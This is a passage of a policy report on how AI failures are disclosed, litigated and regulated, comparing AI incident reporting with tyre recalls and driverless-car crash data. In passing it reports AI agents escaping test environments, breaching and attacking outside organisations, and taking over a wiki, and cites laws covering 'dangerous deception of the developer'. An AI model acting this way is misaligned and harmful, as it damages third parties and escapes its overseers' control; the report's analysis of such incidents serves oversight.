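After the wiki reports, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On September 16 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes the examples it will report. Any employee can propose a case. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, take longer. Fried and Sabin report that the company favours disclosure even when a case's significance is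 uncertain, and that staff can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. OpenAI also wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, which suggests that the current ones still require a good deal of judgement.

Anthropic describes many of its models' failures in system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a 2026 collection, includes 24 cases from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared only two more cases, both anonymously. Anthropic's share is probably large because it publishes so much detail, and the collection includes only incidents with a sufficient description.

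Developers also publish reports on people they caught using their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. The companies choose these cases as examples, so the reports can show how people misuse the models but not how often. Totals of banned accounts are closer to a count of misuse, but they include only what the company caught, and one person may open many accounts.

### What disclosure costs and what it brings

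Disclosing a failure can attract regulators' attention. OpenAI breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic revealed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Union's AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

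In December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales, or $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission may lack the power to go further, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches.

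Disclosure may not have caused the investigations, because the agents had hacked outside organisations, any of which might have gone to the authorities or the press. OpenAI and Anthropic faced formal questions despite being open, but nobody knows how the Commission would have treated a company that hid a similar breach. Staying silent can also hurt a company. When outsiders exposed the wiki incident, OpenAI had to explain both what its agents had done and why it had kept quiet.

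Some evidence suggests that investors reward warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may trust such companies more, or they may have already allowed for the risk in the share price. Either way, a company can get this benefit from a general warning without publishing failure counts.

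Customers may be less forgiving if they mistake the developer that discloses the most for the least safe, as with the incident databases. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI would presumably benefit from one, because its rivals would then have to publish comparable cases.

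Publicity can also lead companies to improve their products. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an independent audit after which AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people. But the providers did not choose to publish those results, so the audit supports outside measurement more than voluntary disclosure.

### How contracts divide the losses

Whether a company measures failures also depends on who pays for the losses they cause. Business contracts for AI services commonly cap what the developer can owe a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose a customer pays $240,000 a year for an AI service, and a failure costs it $3 million. Even if the developer is clearly at fault, it owes at most $240,000, and the customer or its insurer bears at least $2.76 million. The developer may owe nothing if the contract also excludes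 the kind of loss involved, such as lost profits.

Now suppose the developer has 1,000 such customers, and each has a 1% chance of a failure in a given year. A $5 million programme of measurement and repairs would halve that chance:

| | Expected yearly loss | Saved by halving the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| Each deployer | $27,600 | $13,800 |
| Everyone together | $30 million | $15 million |

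The programme would save three times what it costs, but the developer would lose $3.8 million by paying for it, and no deployer would spend $5 million to save $13,800. Without a cap, the developer would bear the whole loss in this example and would have a financial reason to pay. The cap therefore removes most of the developer's financial incentive, even though the developer holds the usage logs and can repair the model.

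Liability caps do not entirely remove the developer's incentive to buy the programme. A customer that loses $3 million may cancel its contract, and if each failure also cost the developer $1 million in future profit, the programme would save the developer another $5 million and be worth buying. A contract also generally binds only those who sign it, so a patient injured by a hospital's AI tool may still be able to sue the developer, although the hospital may have agreed to cover the developer's costs.

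Deployers have more reason than developers to measure failures because they bear most of the loss. But each can measure only its own cases, and a written record of failures could later help someone who sues it. This risk is one of the reasons for strategic ignorance. A reliable failure rate would help a deployer negotiate. In the example, raising the liability cap from $240,000 to $1 million would cost the developer an expected $7,600 a year per customer. A developer that knew its failure rate could sell the higher cap for a little more than that, while one that didn't would probably refuse or charge much more.

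Intellectual property is the main exception. Many developers promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, and to pay any resulting damages, often without the usual cap. The promise typically has conditions, for example that the customer did not switch off safety filters or try to copy a protected work.

Under this exception the developer, not the customer, pays for infringement, so it has good reason to test how often its models reproduce protected text. It also receives the claims, because customers must notify it to get its help. A developer could therefore compare claims with usage more easily for copyright than for almost any other failure. It has less reason to publish the result, because copyright owners could use it against the developer. Customers have little reason to count losses that the developer covers.

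Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the risk type to investors in advance for 58% of incidents in which they had provided the AI system, but for only 24% of those in which they had just deployed it. One might expect the reverse if caps leave deployers with most of the losses. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can leave out risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing the model without telling them.

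## What do lawsuits reveal and conceal?

A lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain a company's internal counts without its consent. In the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, and a judge can enforce the demand. But the people who pay for discovery want to win or settle a particular case, and they stop when they have enough evidence to do that.

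### Who pays for the evidence

Few injured people can afford an investigation, so their lawyers often pay for it in return for a share of the damages. Suppose a claim against a chatbot's developer is worth $900,000, the lawyer's share is a third, and the chance of winning is 40%. An expert who examines the chatbot's logs charges $50,000 and raises that chance to 60%, which is worth $60,000 to the lawyer. A study of how often the chatbot fails across all its users costs $400,000 and adds another 10 percentage points, worth $30,000, so the lawyer hires the expert but doesn't commission the study.

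With 50 similar clients, the same study would be worth $1.5 million to the lawyer, so lawyers in mass litigation can sometimes justify paying to measure a failure rate. The lawyer still has no reason to publish the rate, and would probably drop the subject if it turned out to be low.

Defendants pay for evidence that their system worked or that something else caused the harm. Their liability insurers often fund the defence and want to end it cheaply. Some developers cover their own losses, which then don't enter insurers' claims records. CSIS reports, for example, that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

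State attorneys general have the best reason to look beyond one victim. They spend public money, can often demand documents before suing, and may seek penalties that depend on the number of violations. In June 2026 a coalition of them opened an investigation into a wide range of OpenAI's activities. But they too need only enough evidence to prove that a company broke the law, and they can count violations without counting how often the product was used.

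### From injury to judgment

| Stage | What usually becomes public | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Nothing | Harms that victims never notice or never connect with AI |
| Claim to the company or its insurer | Nothing | Complaints that the company pays privately or the victim abandons |
| Filing | The claimant's allegations | Losses too small to interest a lawyer, and disputes that a contract sends to private arbitration |
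| Discovery | Documents that the parties file openly in court | Most internal records, including any usage figures |
| Settlement | The fact that the case ended | Often the amount, the cause and the evidence |
| Judgment | Findings about one claimant or group | Whatever happened to everyone else |

Suppose an AI billing tool overcharges 20,000 customers by $150 each and causes five others to lose their homes. The five will probably find lawyers. The 20,000 could sue together unless their contracts forbid group claims. A researcher who relied on court records might then find only the five lost homes and conclude that the tool's failures are rare and catastrophic, when nearly all of them were small.

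### What the lawsuit counts measure

The most quoted figure comes from the insurer Testudo, whose count of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The count is cumulative, and *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) puts it at more than 700. Growth of 978% is an almost elevenfold increase, so the count started at only about 65.

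Other counts give very different totals and growth rates. The table compares Testudo's figures with those from Ocean Tomo, an intellectual-property consultancy; AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026); and the *Master list of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks copyright cases. The website's editors keep updating the list.

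| Source | What it counts | Total | Growth from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testudo | US suits related to generative AI | More than 700 by 2025 | 137% |
| Ocean Tomo | AI-focused suits | More than 350 | 35% (62 to 84 new suits) |
| AI Law Wiki | AI cases in US federal district courts | 168 by early 2026 | 327% (22 to 94 new suits) |
| ChatGPT Is Eating the World | US copyright suits against AI companies | 46 by June 2025 | Not given |

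Many of these suits do not concern a failure. In Testudo's data, patent claims make up 11.9% of cases and copyright claims 11.2%. A patent suit can arise because a product works well and uses somebody else's invention. Another 10.2% are personal injury claims, a label that here covers invasions of privacy and misuse of personal data.

Filings can also grow while failures per use fall. Testudo's lawsuit figures grew 59% from 2023 to 2024 and 137% the year after. If those figures are for new suits, yearly filings rose about 3.8-fold in two years. The usage index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* rose about 19-fold over the same period, so suits per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. This doesn't show that AI became safer, because people may sue years after an injury, and the index covers use outside the United States. It also doesn't independently confirm that report's incident-to-usage ratio,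 because that ratio already includes lawsuits.

AI is also making it cheaper to sue. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) describes people using chatbots to write their own legal papers. One law firm found that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025. Another found that suits by people without lawyers under the federal Fair Housing Act rose 69% in the first nine months of that year. If people with complaints about AI also sue this way, the number of suits will rise even if the number of failures does not.

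### A count of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a free public list of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations to cases that do not exist. On October 10, 2026, the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026).

The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, or about three a day, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). From then until October 2026 it grew by about five a day. The article argues that better detection probably doesn't explain the growth, because people would then have found more cases from 2023 and 2024 as well. That argument is weak. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material,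 and judges seldom go back to check the citations in old briefs.

Nobody knows how many court papers people draft with AI, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the list. Laboratory tests come closer because they have a denominator. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and others, who found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. But such tests cannot show how many errors a lawyer would have caught before filing.

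This list depends on unusual conditions, because opposing lawyers are paid to check citations, false ones are easy to prove, and judges describe them in public documents. Charlotin finds and classifies the decisions, but other people have already paid for the detection. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) notes that he offers a citation checker with paid plans, so he may also benefit commercially. By contrast, when a doctor relies on an invented dosage, the patient has no opponent checking the notes.

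### Settlements and protective orders

Both sides of a case can profit from secrecy. Suppose publicity about one settlement would lead three more victims to bring claims costing the company $400,000 each. The company would pay up to $1.2 million extra to keep the settlement secret, and the claimant and their lawyer would share however much of that they could negotiate. The other three victims, who may not know they have a claim, take no part in the negotiation.

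Under a typical protective order, a company marks a document from discovery confidential, and the other side may then use it only in that case. This speeds up discovery, because the parties don't have to fight over each page, and it can protect trade secrets or medical records. But the claimant's lawyer gets the documents either way and has little reason to spend a client's money arguing for public access.

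In the Haeger family's lawsuit over Goodyear's G159 tyre, a protective order kept Goodyear's documents from the public. The court noted in the ruling reproduced as Public Justice's *Haeger Order Granting Motion to Unseal* (2025) that, when the order began, the family had not tried to show that the tyre was dangerous enough to justify telling the public. The court had therefore seen no need for outsiders to have the documents, except possibly the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Goodyear then produced large quantities of documents under the order. In 2016 it had the order changed so that it could ask NHTSA to keep the family's submission confidential.

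Only an outside group with no damages to win, the Center for Auto Safety, argued for the public. It asked to join the case in July 2017, and a judge in Arizona ended the protective orders in April 2018, according to its *Arizona Judge Rules that Goodyear Cannot Keep Court Documents* (2018). By then NHTSA had opened an investigation into the tyre.

A judge in an AI case could release monthly totals of uses and flagged failures without releasing other users' conversations. A developer could fairly object to releasing the conversations, but that is a poor reason to seal the totals.

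### Privilege and the unwritten report

Lawyers can keep findings confidential even before anyone sues. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material prepared because a lawsuit seems likely. If a company's lawyer hires investigators after a failure, these rules may cover what the investigators write.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how legal privilege affects investigations of cyberattacks. It is based on 69 interviews held between 2020 and 2022, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, according to *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), which used the same interviews. The researchers recruited partly from firms that cyber insurers had approved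 to handle policyholders' breaches, and sent participants a summary of the findings to check.

None of the 23 lawyers in the main analysis always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, since it would have to "document all the screw ups". Many lawyers said that two court decisions, including a 2020 ruling over a data breach at the bank Capital One, made them doubt they could keep such reports confidential. One lawyer commissioned written reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling and no more than about 25% of the time afterwards.

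Lawyers were more willing to request a report if the company had been breached despite strong security, and less willing if its security was very poor. Even a complete collection of the existing reports would therefore probably include too few of the worst failures.

Insurers almost never received written findings, even for breaches they were paying for. Lawyers briefed them by phone, and one broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them photograph the slides. Insurers mostly accepted this because they would also have to pay if a report helped somebody sue their client. Privilege was only part of the reason insurers learned so little. Some feared losing business if they demanded more, and one insurer admitted that most insurers would not know how to read a forensic report.

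Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. The finding is still hard to dismiss, because many of these lawyers were describing their own habits. The researchers propose protecting investigators' work whether or not a lawyer hired them, while requiring companies to disclose specified evidence about each breach. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects the same problem with AI. It suggests that insurers require a structured report before settling major claims, and that governments change discovery rules so that companies have less reason to hide what they learn.

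Privilege may conceal less about AI than about cyberattacks, because it protects communications rather than the underlying facts. A claimant can still demand the system's logs, though someone must pay to analyse them. Companies can also lose privilege. In October 2025 a US magistrate judge held that OpenAI had waived privilege over its reasons for deleting book data taken from Library Genesis, an unauthorised online library, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

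### How the Firestone lawsuits led to a failure rate

The best argument for litigation is that it sometimes forces a company to disclose failure counts it wanted to hide. It did so with Firestone tyres whose treads could peel off at speed, often on Ford Explorers, but the process took years.

The first lawsuits over Firestone tyres date from 1992, according to an account republished by Roberts Law Firm. CBS News' *Hush Money* reported that many ended in secret settlements, so lawyers and victims' families knew of the alleged defect long before the public did. In one 1999 settlement, described in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Secret settlements*, the victim's lawyer had to give Firestone the burst tyre, return its documents and keep the terms confidential.

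Claimants' lawyers may have contributed to the silence. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that lawyers had known of the defects in 1996 but had not told NHTSA about their cases, leaving its complaint database nearly empty. In The Auto Channel's *Strategic Safety Clarifies the New York Times Article* (2001), Strategic Safety, whose work the article described, denied that the database was nearly empty. Whatever happened in this case, a claimant's lawyer can have a reason to stay quiet, because an investigation that clears the product would weaken the client's claim.

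In August 2000 Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres, about 6.5 million of them still on the road. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres it was investigating to 271 deaths and more than 800 injuries. After the recall, the two companies still refused to hand over some documents in a Texas lawsuit unless the court issued a protective order, according to Public Citizen (2000), a consumer group that opposed them in court. Claybrook (2000) announced in *Statement by Joan Claybrook on Disclosure of Firestone Court Documents* that Firestone had agreed on October 2 to release its test results, quality records and data on tyres returned under warranty.

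In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, the Princeton economists Krueger and Mas (2002) then compared tyre failures with production by factory and year, which no litigant had needed to do in public. They calculated that owners had returned one in every 400 tyres made in 1995 at the factory in Decatur, Illinois, because of tread separation. The true rate was higher, since the warranty did not cover every tyre and some owners never claimed. Tyres made at Decatur during a bitter labour dispute from 1994 to 1996 failed more often than tyres made there at other times or tyres made at other factories.

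Krueger and Mas credit the recall, congressional hearings and scores of lawsuits with making the data public. Eight years of litigation alone had not been enough. The economists could study Firestone only because its tyres had already caused a scandal, so the case is a poor guide to how often lawsuits reveal a failure rate.

### What the TREAD Act made public

The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act became law on November 1, 2000, about three months after the recall. It led NHTSA to require quarterly "early warning" data from about 500 manufacturers of vehicles, tyres and child seats. The manufacturers must report both possible failures and the number of products made, so NHTSA can calculate failure rates without waiting for a lawsuit. These rates are per product made rather than per mile driven, and they include deaths and injuries alleged in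 claims, whether or not the product was at fault.

The public gets much less. NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2007) set these rules:

| Early-warning data | Public under the 2007 rule? |
|---|---|
| Number of cars and other light vehicles made | Yes |
| Number of tyres, child seats and other vehicles made | No |
| Reports of deaths and injuries | Generally, unless a manufacturer obtains confidentiality for a particular report |
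| Property damage claims | No general rule |
| Numbers of consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports from staff, dealers and fleets | No |

An outsider can divide the deaths and injuries reported for cars by the number made, but for tyres, the product that prompted the law, both the number made and the warranty returns are secret. Nobody could repeat the Decatur calculation using only the public part of the early-warning data.

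The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) kept vehicle makers' figures on warranty claims and consumer complaints confidential. From 2004 to 2006, makers of light vehicles alone reported nearly 163 million claims and 9.5 million complaints. NHTSA relied on an exemption in freedom-of-information law for data whose release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. Under the court decisions it followed, it could not weigh that harm against the public's interest in safety. It also wanted to avoid ruling on about 2,000 confidentiality requests a year, when it normally handled about 450.

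Public Citizen sued for more disclosure, and the tyre industry's trade association joined the case to argue for almost none. A district court rejected the association's claim that the TREAD Act itself required secrecy. In 2007 NHTSA still expected tyre companies, unlike most other manufacturers, to ask for their reports of deaths to be kept confidential. It cited Goodyear, which was already making such requests every quarter.

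## What do governments require companies to report?

The TREAD Act makes carmakers tell NHTSA how many vehicles they built and how many deaths and injuries people blame on those vehicles. Lawmakers have not asked the same of AI developers. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make some developers report serious incidents, but none requires them to report how much people used the system that failed. Driverless cars are the main exception, because regulators and companies already count their miles.

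### What regulators gain and what holds them back

A regulator that hears about a fault early can act before more people are hurt. The European Commission's notice about draft reporting guidance, *AI Act* (2025), gives this as one aim of incident reports, along with accountability and public trust. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, adds that reports help a government see where its existing powers are enough and where it needs new ones. If most reported harms were fraud, for example, consumer-protection agencies might be able to handle them without a new AI law.

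Governments have been slow, though, to pay for people to read the reports. EU countries had until August 2, 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that by July 2026 only five countries had formally notified the Commission of a contact point, and three more had named one provisionally. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that nine of the 27 countries had all their authorities in place in June.

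Regulators may also lack the legal power to follow up. The EU AI Act's first enforcement test is a dispute over whether the law covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Companies resist reporting duties partly because of the cost. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European companies asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. A year later the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

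A regulator also takes a risk by collecting data, because the records may later show that it knew of a danger and did nothing. In 1998 an analyst at the insurer State Farm emailed NHTSA about 21 failures of Firestone tyres. NHTSA did not open its investigation until May 2000, and members of Congress later asked why it had not acted sooner.

### Five reporting duties

The EU imposes one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The three American laws cover only frontier models. In each case the developer pays to investigate the incident and write the report.

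| | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU: general-purpose models (Article 55) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2, 2026 on paper, but December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 2027 or January 2028 |
| Who reports | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
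| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar serious harms | Catastrophic harm, injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, or dangerous deception of the developer | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
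| Who may see it | National authorities and the Commission | The EU's AI Office | The state's emergency office; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary | An office in the state's financial regulator | A state agency |
| Exposure reported? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Who bears the cost | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must also hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 |

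The duty to report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. The EU did not explicitly postpone this duty, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts or medical devices. Until then, a developer could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

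Many older systems may stay outside the rules even after those dates. The AI Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if the developer significantly changes its design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027, never significantly change its design, and never have to file an EU incident report about it. Since AI developers update their products often, many systems may soon lose this exemption, but it also gives developers a reason to describe an update as minor.

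Once the duty to report applies, the deadlines are short. According to the copy of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they run from when the developer learns of the incident or, in some cases, when the deployer does. The developer can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on these rules by August 2025, but it had published only a draft by July 2026.

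Some of these reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that a company reports to the AI Office if its AI system runs on its own general-purpose model. This could help with counting, since one office would receive reports about the same product from several countries.

### The first reports

The duty on general-purpose models has already produced at least one report. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the German wiki that its agents took over. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the Commission did not name the rule that required the report or the date it arrived.

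OpenAI may have reported a case that the law did not cover. Hennis, who writes for a company that trains businesses in AI compliance, suggests two reasons. OpenAI had just promised to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. It had also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That wording makes it less risky to report a doubtful case, though the Commission can still impose a fine.

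The code also mentions near misses, which the AI Act does not. Developers must consider them when identifying risks, and must reassess their safety plans if near misses suggest that a risk has become unacceptable. The largest developers should therefore have internal records of events that nearly caused harm, but they have to report only serious incidents.

No public authority appears to have published a count of AI incident reports yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on November 16, 2026 about enforcement and technological developments, including incidents. California's emergency office must start publishing yearly summaries in January 2027. These will combine and anonymise the reports, so readers may learn how many there were but won't be able to compare developers.

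Illinois signed its law on July 6, 2026, becoming the third state to regulate frontier developers in this way, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Lawyers' summaries leave some doubt about when companies must start reporting. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and that duties on safety frameworks and audits follow in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as saying that incident reporting also starts in 2028. The deadlines in the table come from Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, which describes the bill that the legislature passed.

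The Illinois audits could become a second source of information. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit. The state can ask for the full report. But auditors will examine how the developer manages risks, which does not require counting failures.

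### Why severe incidents give no general rate

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Few events will approach that threshold, and a chatbot that encourages one user's suicide or hiring software that wrongly rejects 10,000 people would probably not qualify. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, all three states also exclude harm from information that was already public, and harm done in combination with other software unless the model materially contributed.

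The European definition is much broader, because a single death is enough, but it would still cover only a tiny share of failures. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a year, one in 100,000 harms somebody, and one in 5,000 of those harms is a death or serious injury. The regulator can then expect two reports a year, out of 10,000 harms.

With numbers that small, the regulator could not tell whether the chatbot was becoming more dangerous. If the true danger doubled, the expected number of reports would rise from two to four, but there would still be a 24% chance of receiving two or fewer. If nothing changed, there would be a 14% chance of receiving four or more. (Both figures assume that the incidents are independent and that the developer reports every one.)

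If a chatbot causes 10,000 harms, its company might have to report only the two severe ones. If the company also reported the number of conversations, the regulator could calculate the rate of severe harm, but not the general failure rate. The regulator could estimate the other 9,998 harms only if it knew that one in 5,000 is severe, and that share can change. For example, a new safety filter might prevent most suicides without reducing the chatbot's bad tax advice.

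Severe-incident reports are still useful because companies must file them within days, while logs with the details still exist. To calculate a failure rate, a regulator would need a count of uses and either reports on a broader set of failures or a sample of ordinary use.

### How regulators count driverless crashes and miles

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. A crash can qualify if the system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers far smaller events than the AI laws do, including driverless-car crashes in which nobody was hurt.

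NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies got five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report driverless-car crashes that caused only minor damage, below $1,000, or driver-assistance crashes that were notable only because a vehicle needed towing. Crash counts from after the change will therefore be lower than earlier ones even if driving is no safer.

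The data collected under the federal order are not enough alone to calculate a crash rate, because they do not include matching mileage. Lin and colleagues list other problems that NHTSA acknowledges: early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several companies may report the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others.

California collects driverless-car mileage from companies, at least for testing, and requires them to report each test collision within ten days. Compulsory reporting is much faster than news coverage. The average delay for driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database was 170 days, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

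California's numbers also have gaps. Lin and colleagues note that the older reports left out driving in other states and on private roads, and that different rules applied once a company moved from testing to commercial service. The state has since adopted new rules that require more safety data, so the older and newer figures may not be comparable.

### A comparison with human drivers

The best-known rates come from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In December 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re published a comparison based on insurance claims. It covered 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

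Swiss Re estimated how many claims human drivers would have generated over the same distance in the same areas. Its benchmark drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

| Liability claims | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 0.36 | 3.08 | 88% |
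| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 92% |

The counts are small, but the difference is too large to be luck. If claims follow a Poisson distribution and the human benchmark is exact, the 95% range for the reduction is about 78% to 95% for property damage and 72% to 99% for bodily injury. Waymo also had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars with modern safety features.

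Employees of Waymo and Swiss Re wrote the study, and both companies have an interest in the result. Waymo wants passengers and permits, while Swiss Re wants to sell insurance for driverless cars. But outsiders could not have done the same work, because only Waymo had its full claims and mileage records, and only an insurer had a benchmark of that size. Lin and colleagues describe this as a general tension in evaluating AI, because the organisation with the best data often has a stake in the answer. They suggest open methods and independent replication where possible.

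The study also counts claims rather than crashes. People claim against Waymo when they think its car was at fault, so the study provides little information about crashes that other drivers caused. Both injury claims were still open when the study appeared and might have closed without payment. Insurers know where customers keep their cars better than where they drive them, so the two groups matched only approximately.

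Waymo has also compared its crashes with human benchmarks, in studies that do not depend on who files a claim. Lin and colleagues discuss one that covered 7.14 million miles. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company calculated that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had.

Death rates take much longer to measure. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The evidence that Waymo prevents injuries is therefore much stronger than the evidence on deaths.

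### Why the companies supplied the data

The most obvious reason companies report is that they need permits. California requires one to test driverless cars on its roads, and the state can attach conditions to it or withdraw it. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the driverless-taxi business in December 2024.

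Most chatbot developers don't need a permit to release a product, so regulators can't withhold one to make them hand over usage figures. A fine for failing to report an incident gives regulators less leverage than withholding a permit would, because they must first find out that the incident happened.

Driverless-car companies also need the public's trust, because people have to be willing to ride in the cars and cities have to tolerate them on their streets. Good safety figures are therefore worth money. This fits the prediction that companies will publish good results and withhold bad ones. Waymo publishes far more than the law requires, and its results are good. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep the written descriptions of its crashes confidential.

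The last reason is that miles are easy to count. The car records them automatically, the total contains no information about individual passengers, and crashes per mile is already the usual measure for human drivers. A driverless-taxi company also tends to develop the software, run the cars and learn about the crashes, so it can calculate a rate from its own records, whereas a chatbot developer and a hospital would have to combine theirs.

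### What can still mislead

Each year, California published how many miles companies' driverless cars covered in testing and the number of "disengagements", when a human took over from the software. Lin and colleagues point out that the state never designed these reports for comparing companies, but for years journalists used them to rank companies because the calculation was easy.

Suppose one company tests self-driving cars in a crowded city and tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They take over 50 times in 100,000 miles, and two of those takeovers prevent a crash. A second company tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait. They take over five times in the same distance, and three of those takeovers prevent a crash. The first company's disengagement rate is ten times higher, but without the takeovers, the second company's software would have crashed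 more often, and on easier roads. If companies know they will be ranked by this rate, they have a reason to tell drivers to wait.

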